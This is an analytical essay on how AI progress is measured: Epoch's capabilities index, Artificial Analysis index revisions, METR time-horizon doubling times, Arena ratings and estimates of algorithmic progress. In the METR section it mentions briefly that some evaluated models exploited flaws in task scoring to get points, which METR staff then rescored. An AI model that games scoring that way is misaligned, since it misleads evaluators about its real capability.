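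The assumed S-shaped (logistic) curve affects the top of the scale. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a rise from 50% to 60% adds about 2 index points, and a rise from 90% to 99% adds about 11. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. If that line is as steep as the middle of the logistic curve, the rise from 90% to 99% adds only about 2 points. The two curves fitted the existing scores about equally well (the logistic explained 86.4% of the variation and the straight line 86.8%), so the fit gives no reason to prefer the logistic, which Epoch uses. No single test determines a model's index score, but if a model scores close to 100% on several tests, part of its lead comes from this assumption.

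Epoch uses average scores per benchmark because results on individual questions are often unavailable, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. The index also reduces all abilities to a single number, although Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires recognising places in pictures. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four numbers instead of one, but its results are unstable. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, which shifted by months or years its forecasts of when AI models will match human experts.

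### An index built as a weighted average

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages benchmark scores without using a model of difficulty. Version 5.0.1 has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Mistral Large 4, for example, scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories and 26.0 overall (Raschka, *AA Intelligence Index*).

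Fixed weights determine how much each test adds to the index. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, counts for 15%, so a gain of 10 percentage points on it adds 1.5 index points. Another 15% comes from AA-Briefcase, in which models carry out office projects and judges compare their work. Artificial Analysis turns these comparisons into an Elo rating, subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a gain of 100 rating points adds 0.75 index points. The index also gives a 5% weight to hallucinating less.

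A weighted average of test scores cannot rise above 100, and it rises more slowly as models approach the limit on the easier tests. Artificial Analysis therefore replaces tests that no longer distinguish between the best models. The new tests are harder, so the scores of models that have not changed fall. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that version 4.0 of the index lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below. Replacing tests lowered scores again, by a smaller amount, between June and September 2026.

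| Date in 2026 | Version | Highest score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | 4.1 | 60 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 6 August | 4.1.1 | 63 | Claude Opus 5 |
| 7 September | 4.3 | 53 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |

Opus 5 must have lost at least 10 points in a month, since no model scored above 53 on the new version. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because the best models had saturated it, and added AA-Briefcase and a test on long documents. Version 4.3 then added a harder test of work in a computer terminal, and Artificial Analysis raised the share of the index based on private tasks or answers from 40% to 45% to make gaming harder. These changes probably made the index a better guide to which model to use. They also mean that a line through the three top scores would show AI getting worse over a summer when the leading developers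 released stronger models.

A yearly rate on this index therefore makes sense only within one version, and versions seldom last long enough to measure it. The rise from 60 to 63 took seven weeks, a pace of about 21 points a year. But part of that rise came from a change in grading. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade the answers and reported that this raised scores slightly. Even within a version, 21 points would mean 21 more percentage points of weighted success on that version's tests, and the same improvement in the models would produce a different number on the next version's tests.

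A blogger writing as datamager built a continuous series from the company's published results, recovering old leaderboards from the Internet Archive and linking four versions of the index with item response theory. This method keeps each model's score fixed after its first calculation and adjusts only the difficulty of new tests. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scores 1,200 points, GPT-5 scores 1,571 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, scores 1,900. The scale has no upper limit, so new tests do not lower the top models' scores.

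The blogger's scale shows a slowdown that ECI does not. It rises about 580 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and about 360 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop of nearly 40%. Between the same models, ECI rises 11.5 and then 12 points a year. The blogger has not published the code, and three models are too few to establish a trend. Both series treat difficulty in the same general way, so the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests, the settings used to run the models, or the rule that freezes old scores.

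## Time horizons and their doubling times

The time horizon uses how long people take on tasks to convert a model's passes and failures into minutes, whereas Epoch's index sets its scale using two anchor models. METR followed essentially the same procedure throughout 2025 and early 2026, yet it published doubling times of 207, 196, 131 and 89 days. Most of that spread comes from which models the trend line includes, and the rest comes from a change of tasks.

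### From tasks to a trend line

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The tasks take humans from a few seconds to about 30 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives examples from the first version. In a three-second task, the model must identify which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, it must work out from examples how to convert data between two formats and write a program that does so. In an eight-hour task, it must make a tool for testing stock trades run 30 times faster.

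To estimate how long each task takes a human, METR pays professionals to attempt it with the same instructions as the AI. They have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts and leaves out failed ones, though in the original study people succeeded in only 286 of 558 timed attempts at tasks of a minute or longer. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

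Each AI model then attempts every task about six times, with software tools and limits on time and text. METR's staff look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring to get points, and rescore them. METR scores every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, it sets the pass mark at human performance.

METR fits a separate logistic curve for each model, the same curve that links horizons to Elo points. To keep related tasks from counting too heavily, METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the fitted curve. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates, using only models that set a record on release. The slope gives the doubling time.

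The doubling time is more certain than any single model's time horizon. METR estimates a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the new suite, with a 95% range of 170 to 729 minutes. But if the suite's two-hour tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, they raise every model's horizon together, which moves the trend line up without making it steeper.

Conventions for measuring human time also affect horizons more than doubling times. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the average task by about 25%, according to Thomas Kwa, writing for METR. If every task's recorded length rises by the same factor, so does every horizon, and the doubling time does not change. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. Counting failed human attempts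 raised horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose recorded times rise as the 1.1th power of true times, so that METR overstates the length of long tasks more than short ones. Each true doubling of the horizon then appears as 1.1 doublings, and a true doubling time of 144 days appears as 131. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would understate the length of those tasks and so understate growth. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened.

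### Why the same procedure gives four rates

The doubling time of 207 days comes from the original paper, whose trend runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Its 95% interval is 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR reported 196 days for the same 170 tasks, after adding models up to Opus 4.5. The newer models probably account for the 11-day difference, since o3 was already above the original trend line. The intervals for the two estimates overlap almost entirely.

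Later starting dates make a much larger difference. The table separates them from the change of suite in January 2026.

| Line fitted to models since | Original suite, 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (3.6 times a year) | 196 days (3.6 times a year) |
| 2023 | 165 days (4.6 times a year) | 131 days (6.9 times a year) |
| 2024 | 109 days (10 times a year) | 89 days (17 times a year) |

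On the original suite, moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 raises the rate from 1.9 doublings a year (one every 196 days) to 3.4. Changing the suite then raises it to 4.1 (one every 89 days). With the changes made in that order, the later start date explains about two-thirds of the total increase in the rate.

A trend line fitted from 2019 has to pass near GPT-2, which had a horizon of about two seconds, and it averages the slower early years with the recent ones. A line fitted from 2024 avoids this but uses far fewer models. The original paper reported a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models alone. By January 2026, the same suite gave 109 days for models since 2024, because the fit included another year of releases. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* described the resulting trend as tenfold growth a year and noted that the paper's early sign of a speed-up was based on only six data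 points.

The new suite made the trend steeper by lowering the horizons of early models and raising those of recent ones. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, released 29 months later, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 138 minutes on the old suite, doubling every 6.2 months, and from 3.5 to 214 minutes on the new one, doubling every 4.9 months.

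The 2019 line does not change, because METR combined its old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones instead of rerunning those models, and because the revisions to later models' horizons happened to cancel out over the longer period. METR also changed the software that runs its evaluations, but this had little effect. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

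METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so have a slightly different underlying trend. This explanation is reasonable, and it means that the doubling times of 131 and 89 days are estimates for a somewhat different mixture of work, so neither column of the table is a correction of the other. METR considers the newer mixture better overall, mainly because it has more long tasks.

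However, most of those long tasks have no human timings. Kwa relayed a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The error would matter most for the shortest trend line. An 89-day doubling time amounts to about seven doublings from early 2024 to November 2025. If one of these came from overestimated task lengths, the true doubling time would be about 103 days. The horizon has doubled about 13 times since 2019, so the same error would lengthen the doubling time over that period by only about 8%.

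### The correction of March 2026

METR's fitting program was supposed to find the horizon and slope that made each model's passes and failures most likely. Until 3 March 2026 it also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, a common technique called regularisation. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow.

A shallower curve raises the 50% horizons of strong models and lowers those of weak ones. Suppose a strong model solves 80% of two-hour tasks. Its curve reaches 50% at eight hours with a slope of 1, and at 9.3 hours with a slope of 0.9. A weak model that solves 20% of two-minute tasks has a horizon of 30 seconds with the steeper curve and 26 seconds with the shallower one. The mistake therefore widened the gap between strong and weak models' horizons. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones,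 and generally raised 80% horizons.

The effect on the doubling time is small. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so if the latest models lost that much and those of early 2024 lost nothing, the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 93. This is only a rough figure because METR did not restate its January doubling times in the March note.

Other modeling choices matter more for the newest models. Alexander Barry, who wrote the METR note on the correction, tried curves with thicker tails, a single slope for all models, and methods that assume no particular curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

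Barry was least sure about the errors in task lengths. The longest estimates in a noisy list are more likely to be too high than too low, just as the top scorers in an exam are more likely to have been lucky than unlucky. To measure the effect, he added extra noise to the task lengths, saw how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. This reduced the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. With private tasks only, it was 5 hours 20 minutes.

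The highest and lowest of these figures differ by about 1.2 doublings, or more than three months of progress at the 89-day rate. Barry stressed that the method is fragile. The same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. Still, most of his alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, and noise had no substantial effect on models before Opus 4.5. If these corrections are right, the most recent part of the trend is somewhat too steep.

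METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, used much longer tasks than those in this suite. Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that need judgment.

### Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, and refitted METR's data up to Claude Mythos in May 2026.

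They compared their work with a stronger baseline than METR's published method. It uses Barry's version of the logistic curve, with one slope shared by all the models. This had beaten METR's separate slopes in his own tests, and it did better on 11 of Nguyen and Fithian's 12 measures. It writes the log-odds of success as

log-odds = α − β log₂(t)

where α is the ability of the AI model, β is the shared slope and *t* is the human time.

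Their first alternative, Model 1, replaces log₂ *t* with *f*(log₂ *t*), where *f* is a spline, a curve made of smooth pieces joined together, that can bend but never fall. All the AI models share the same curve, so it describes how human time converts into difficulty for AI in general. METR had tried splines without success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each AI model and had too little data for each.

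Model 2 uses item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from the results of all the AI models that attempted it. A task's difficulty is the value expected from the time it takes humans, plus an adjustment shared by its task family and another specific to the task, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. Model 2 also treats repeated runs as partly redundant, since an AI model that passes a task once usually passes it every time. Six passes in six runs of one task are therefore much weaker evidence than passes on six unrelated tasks.

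To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group by fitting each model to the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways, two for the whole success curve and two for the accuracy of the horizons near 50% and 80%, and weighted the task families in three ways, giving 12 measures. Both of their models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12.

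The improvement came largely from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new 50% horizon fell outside METR's 95% range. For the strongest AI models, the three methods give almost the same results. Most comparisons for individual AI models were too noisy to show a difference, so the case for the new methods depends on the pooled results. The reanalysis gives no reason to revise the latest horizons, but it does affect the points from which the recent trend starts.

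### What a flat stretch does to a constant doubling time

Task difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a tenfold increase in the time horizon takes much less extra ability within that range than above it.

To illustrate the consequence with invented numbers, suppose a task's difficulty rises by one unit with every doubling of the time humans need to complete it, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where each doubling adds only a fifth of a unit.

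| | 3 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of the horizon | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Extra ability needed | 0.7 units | 3.3 units |
| Time taken if the horizon doubles every 131 days | 14 months | 14 months |
| Time taken if ability rises one unit every 131 days | 3 months | 14 months |

If the horizon doubled at a constant rate throughout, ability would have to improve five times as fast during the second period as during the first. If ability improved at a constant rate instead, the horizon would grow quickly across the flat stretch and then more slowly, even though the pace of AI research had not changed.

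METR's data seem to fit a constant gain in ability better. Once rescaled, Model 2's ability estimates nearly reproduce METR's chart (R² = 0.996), and do so visibly better than Model 2's own horizons. METR's method therefore seems to recover each model's ability but assign the wrong time horizons to models in the flat stretch. On this reading, the straight line on METR's chart mainly reflects steady growth in ability. A fixed doubling time describes the GPT-4 era less accurately than it describes the models before or after it.

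This matters for the fastest published rates because the lines that start in 2023 and 2024 both begin inside the flat stretch, where METR's new suite gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and GPT-4o one of about 5 minutes. If the horizons at the start of the 2024 line were wrong by a factor of two, a line drawn between its two ends would give a doubling time of 78 or 103 days instead of 89. An error of a few minutes at the start changes the doubling time as much as an error of several hours at the end.

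Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth on METR's chart. They point out that METR's method does not build the growth in, because it fits the horizons without using release dates. They also accept that human time predicts difficulty well over METR's suite as a whole. Their analysis assumes that METR's tasks represent real work, that one number per AI model is enough and that human time has a consistent meaning, all assumptions that many other critics attack. They warn that the straight line may not continue for tasks longer than 30 hours, since the curve could turn flat or steep again beyond the range of their data.

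### Trends at 50% and 80% success

A model that succeeds half the time is of limited use for work that is hard to check, so METR also reports 80% horizons. In the original paper, these were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207. On its tracker, METR describes the two trends as very similar and expects horizons at higher reliability to follow similar trends.

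This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each model's 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. If the slope is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so their doubling times must be identical. Kwa warned that the two horizons are not fully independent. If a model improves only on hard tasks, its fitted curve becomes shallower and its 80% horizon can fall.

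Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. For Opus 4.6, about a year later, Barry's figures imply 12 hours and about 70 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every three months, while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold, doubling about every five months. Anyone who cares about reliable work might conclude that progress was much slower than the 50% horizon suggests.

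But the gap depends heavily on the choice of curve. A single slope for all models puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of five. Keeping the usual separate slopes but correcting for noisy task lengths gives 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of six. Both ratios are within or close to the original range, which suggests that much of the apparent divergence comes from how METR's curve fits the ends of the suite. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve at one end, and Time Horizon 1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain it at the other.

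Time Horizon 1.1 cannot settle the question at much higher reliability. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the whole suite contains. The error rate among those tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because if 2% were broken, no model could reach 99% and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

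## Arena ratings and what a gain in rating measures

An arena needs only people's preferences between two answers, so it can cover any request, whereas time horizons and benchmark indices need tasks that someone can mark right or wrong. The best-known arena began in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. On its main text leaderboard, the best model of November 2026 is roughly 230 points ahead of GPT-4, a gain of about 65 points a year. That rate depends heavily on what people ask and what they notice in the answers. On arenas with harder tasks, the best models pull ahead several times as fast.

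### From votes to ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site's blind contests. A visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and learns their names only after voting for one answer, calling a tie or marking both as bad. The designers asked for comparisons rather than scores because it is hard to get many different people to apply the same marking scheme.

The platform favours pairs of models for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. A vote between a strong model and a weak one adds little, since the result is nearly certain in advance. To keep this selection from skewing the ratings, the fit weights each vote by one divided by the pair's chance of being picked, so a vote from a pair picked 1% of the time counts five times as much as one from a pair picked 5% of the time.

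Early versions of the leaderboard used chess-style Elo updates, which adjust both models' ratings after each contest, so the results depend on the order of the contests. Arena now fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, which suits competitors that do not change between contests. The fit determines only the differences between ratings, so the operators have to set the overall level by convention, as Epoch does for ECI.

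Arena also filters the votes before it fits the ratings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a filter for over-represented prompts removed about 10% of all votes in July 2025, and a check for users trying to make a model reveal its identity flagged just under 4%.

The default text leaderboard corrects for style as well, as LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* notes in its copy of Arena's data. The correction adds a term to the formula:

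log-odds that A wins = θ_A − θ_B + γ(s_A − s_B)

Here *s* measures a feature of the answer, such as its length or its use of headings and lists, and the fit estimates γ from all the votes. Suppose A wins 60% of its contests with B, a lead of 70 points, and A's longer answers give it a 30-point advantage with voters in general. The corrected lead is 40 points. In an early-2025 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, xAI's Grok 3 ranked first at 1,404 points without the correction and third with it. The correction may remove too much, since some long answers win because they have more content. Arena has since developed a similar adjustment for emotional tone, called sentiment control, after newer models became more expressive.

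### The frontier's gain since GPT-4

A 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead. Most gaps near the top are much smaller. On 22 November 2026, after 9.24 million votes on 427 models, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 and Claude Opus 4.7 tenth at 1,501. With a gap of 26 points, the tenth model would win 46% of its contests with the first.

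This leaderboard rates old and new models in a single fit, so their ratings are comparable across the whole period. The ratings marked "about" are interpolated from each model's rank, and those for GPT-4 and GPT-4o could be wrong by 15 points or so.

| Model | Release | Rating, November 2026 | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 1,295 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 1,350 | about 45 |
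| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | about 1,486 | about 90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 1,527 | about 45 |

Frontier ratings began rising faster around the time that reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A 15-point error in GPT-4o's rating would put the first rate between 35 and 60 points a year and the second between 80 and 100, so the second would still be higher. The faster pace has not lasted so far, but the last row covers less than a year, and a strong release in early 2027 could change that.

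Reasoning seems to explain only part of the speed-up. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out four months after GPT-4o and scored around 35 points higher. But two OpenAI models from early 2025 that do not reason before answering, GPT-4.5 and a new version of GPT-4o, had ratings of 1,441 and 1,440 in October 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, when the leader, the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 1,451. Both of these OpenAI models still rank above GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. On the November leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 with a high reasoning setting is seven points ahead of the model's other entry, which is equivalent to a 51% win rate.

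The full gain since 2023 also looks modest in terms of votes. A lead of 230 points corresponds to a win rate of 79%, so the formula implies that voters would prefer the original GPT-4 to the best model of late 2026 about one time in five. Hardly anyone would expect GPT-4 to win that often on a difficult programming task.

### What voters can reward

Many requests to a chatbot are easy enough that both models answer well. On others, the voter does not know enough to tell which answer is correct. In both cases, the better model's advantage has little effect on the vote. Suppose that the better of two models wins 76% of the contests in which the voter can see a difference, a 200-point lead, and half of the rest. If voters can see a difference in 30% of contests, the overall win rate is 58% and the measured lead is 55 points. If models improve and that share falls to 20%, the measured lead shrinks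 to 36 points, even though the better model still wins 76% of the contests in which voters can see a difference.

Arena's own categories fit this account. In November 2025 it introduced Arena Expert, a leaderboard that uses only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, and reported larger differences between models on these prompts. In early 2024, Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with experts' votes, but models then made more mistakes that an ordinary user could catch. In 2026 Arena added a factuality measure that extracts checkable claims from answers and verifies them, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026).

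The voters have also changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 between models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters gave this verdict in a larger share of their votes over time, and controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts barely reduced the rise. People who arrived later were also more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote.

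A drift in voters' standards would distort a leaderboard built on marks out of ten, but it mostly doesn't affect Arena ratings, because they are based on comparisons between models. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share did not change during 2024 (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13).

The share of votes without a winner can affect the size of the gaps between ratings, depending on how the fit treats those votes. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2024, the stronger model won about two-thirds of decisive votes, which is a lead of about 120 points. If ties and "both are bad" votes count as half a win each, the lead is smaller, and it shrinks further as voters get pickier and choose a winner less often. Counted this way, the decline in decisive votes over the first seven and a half months of 2024 would by itself have cut a typical lead from about 83 points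 to about 65, with no change in either model. Arena's update of May 2026 probably widened leads, because it began to count votes from ordinary chat sessions that the site turns into contests, and all of these votes are decisive. These votes also come with longer and harder prompts, and the fit had to correct for two new biases, one towards the answer on the left and another towards models from the same company as the one the visitor had been talking to.

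The mix of models can be even more misleading than the mix of prompts. Chen and colleagues found that the *average* model in Arena's contests gained 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024, nearly 200 a year. The frontier rose about a quarter as fast from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Most of the field in May 2023 was weak early models, and much of the average gain came from stronger ones replacing them. Meanwhile, the share of contests in which visitors rejected both answers rose only slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

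### Testing many variants in private

Developers can test unreleased models on the arena under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) alleged that a few large companies used this to test many variants and publish only the best result, and it counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. The operators disputed parts of the analysis. They said that they invited every developer to submit more models, and that it was not unfair to other developers if one company chose to run more tests.

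How much this inflates a rating depends on whether the variants really differ. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon's rating with a margin of ±10 points after 4,255 votes in the last week of November 2026. If a company tested 20 identical variants with that many votes each, the highest-rated one would be nine or ten points too high on average. New votes after the release would remove this error, and since September 2025 Arena has labelled such scores "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. But if the variants' true ratings vary by a standard deviation of 25 points, the best of 20 would on average beat the typical one by about 47 points. That lead would remain after new votes because people really do prefer that variant, though they may prefer it because it is more pleasant, not more capable.

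Testing multiple variants affects a company's growth rate only if the number of variants changes over time. Always testing 20 variants raises each of the company's ratings by a similar amount, so the growth rate stays about the same. If the company goes from one variant to 20, it gets a one-time jump that looks like progress. In a series that rises by 45 to 90 points a year, a jump of 47 points equals six months to a year of growth.

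### The same method with harder tasks

Arena runs a separate leaderboard for web development, where voters can try out the site or app that each model has built. From 21 August to late November 2026, the top score there rose 131 points, from 1,691 to 1,822, while the top score for text rose 19 points, from 1,508 to 1,527. The web scale does not seem to have drifted upwards, because two models that appear on both dates hardly gained. Qwen 3.8 Max went from 1,669 to 1,671 and Kimi K3 from 1,674 to 1,658. About 14 weeks is too short a period to give a yearly rate for either leaderboard, but the larger gain in web development is what one would expect if voters can see a broken web page more easily than a weak argument.

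Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes GDPval-AA, a rating that differs from arena ratings in both its tasks and its judge. Its tasks come from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of assignments from professional occupations. Models produce documents such as reports and spreadsheets, an AI judge compares the documents in pairs, and the results are converted into Elo-type ratings.

The rating gap between two models can differ widely between leaderboards. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 two months apart in autumn 2025. With reasoning on, Artificial Analysis rated Sonnet 4.5 at 1,324 in April 2026 and Opus 4.5 at 1,452 in June. That 128-point gap implies that Opus 4.5 would win 68% of comparisons between the two. On the text leaderboard they are only about 15 points apart, which implies a 52% win rate for the higher-rated model.

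Reasoning also raises ratings far more on GDPval-AA than on Arena. GPT-5.4 scored 1,342 without reasoning in April and 1,503 at the *low* reasoning setting in June, a difference of 161 points, compared with seven for Opus 4.6 on Arena. These comparisons assume that the GDPval-AA scale did not change in the five weeks between the two sets of ratings. The two measures also rank models differently. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, scored ten points below Sonnet 4.5 on GDPval-AA, although its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, is 52 places above Sonnet 4.5 in Arena's text rankings.

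The frontier on GDPval-AA rose by at least 250 points a year, several times the rate on the text leaderboard. Sonnet 4.5 was among the strongest models in September 2025. By early June 2026, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning was 179 points ahead of it, and 22 entries scored higher still. Part of the faster rise could come from the AI judge, which has biases and may favour work that resembles its own. But reasoning and multi-step work also plausibly matter more for a spreadsheet than for a chat reply, which would make the rise faster too.

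## Effective compute and how much capability each tenfold increase buys

Effective compute describes what goes into a model, so researchers can compare it with the other three units by checking whether each tenfold increase brings the same number of index points or horizon doublings. This comparison isn't neutral, because researchers can count only part of effective compute directly. They infer the rest from test scores, and different tests give very different answers.

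### One factor to count and one to infer

Effective compute is *A* × *C*, where *C* is physical training compute and *A* is the algorithmic multiplier, the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed to reach the same capability. Epoch AI estimates that *C* has grown by a factor of four to five a year for frontier models.

Effective compute depends on which test is used to decide that two models have the same capability. Suppose a company trains a model with five times the compute of its predecessor. On a test of predicting the next word of a text, the old training method would have needed three times as much compute to match the new one. On a test of fixing software bugs, it would have needed 30 times as much, because the new training includes a lot of coding practice. Effective compute has then risen 15-fold on the first test and 150-fold on the second, or 1.2 and 2.2 orders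 of magnitude, and both figures are valid. Forecasters who build their models on effective compute acknowledge this, since they need a capability metric before they can define the multiplier.

Nobody in 2012 trained a model with as much compute as today's models use, so we don't know how well the methods of that time would have worked at that scale. Researchers usually estimate this by training small models with the old method, fitting a curve and extrapolating.

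### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3 times a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 results on two standard collections of text, from models of 2012 to 2023, to estimate how much training compute a model needed to predict the text to a given standard. That amount halved about every eight months (95% range 5 to 14 months), so it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text. It leaves out gains from later stages, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

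*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, lists two other figures close to 3. One is a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The other is an estimate of about 3 times a year, based on the falling prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. The price-based estimate may not confirm a figure for training, because prices reflect the cost of running a model, which can fall without any saving in training.

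Ho and colleagues reached 6 times a year in the Rosetta Stone paper behind ECI, by holding the capability score fixed. They began with three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The members of a family share their data and methods and differ in size, so compute should explain the differences between them. Within each family, capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = *k* ln *C* + *b*

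*k* is the gain from more compute, and *b* is the part of capability that compute does not explain. Ho and colleagues applied the average *k*, 0.168, to frontier models in general and found that *b* rose by 0.297 units a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Because *k* is a divisor inside an exponential, small errors in it have large effects on the estimated saving. The LLaMA 2 family's *k* of 0.20 gives a saving of 4 times a year, while LLaMA 3.1's 0.12 gives 20 times. With only four models in each family, the full range of estimates runs from 1 to 50 times a year. The estimate also depends on which models count as the frontier. Ho and colleagues got about 9 times a year when they used the models with the best algorithms for their date rather than the most capable ones.

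The highest figures are from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, the researcher fitted a line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

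These rates measure *catching up*. A company trying to match an existing model knows the goal is reachable and can train a small model on text from a stronger one. The company that reached that level first had neither advantage. Catch-up rates show how quickly a capability spreads to developers with less compute, but they probably overstate how much algorithmic improvements advance the frontier.

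The individual lines also vary widely, from 2 times a year to 30,000. A critic in the comments suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The researcher removed them and got 16 and 44 times. The critic then withdrew that objection but not the others. Newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and many of them reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the index with reasoning on and 41 with it off, after the same training run. Part of what looks like more efficient training is therefore extra compute used on each answer. MIRI's researcher ultimately expected about 20 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

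The choice of test explains only part of the spread. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the gain from better algorithms also depends on how much compute a developer has. For models trained with about 10^15 operations, a tiny amount by current standards, all the innovations they tested together gave a gain of only 7.9 times over the LSTM, a type of network that predates the Transformer used in today's language models. The gain is far larger at frontier scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts Gundlach and colleagues' total for 2012 to 2023 at 6,930 times, of which a factor of only about 2.6 is the same at every scale. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for most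 of the rest.

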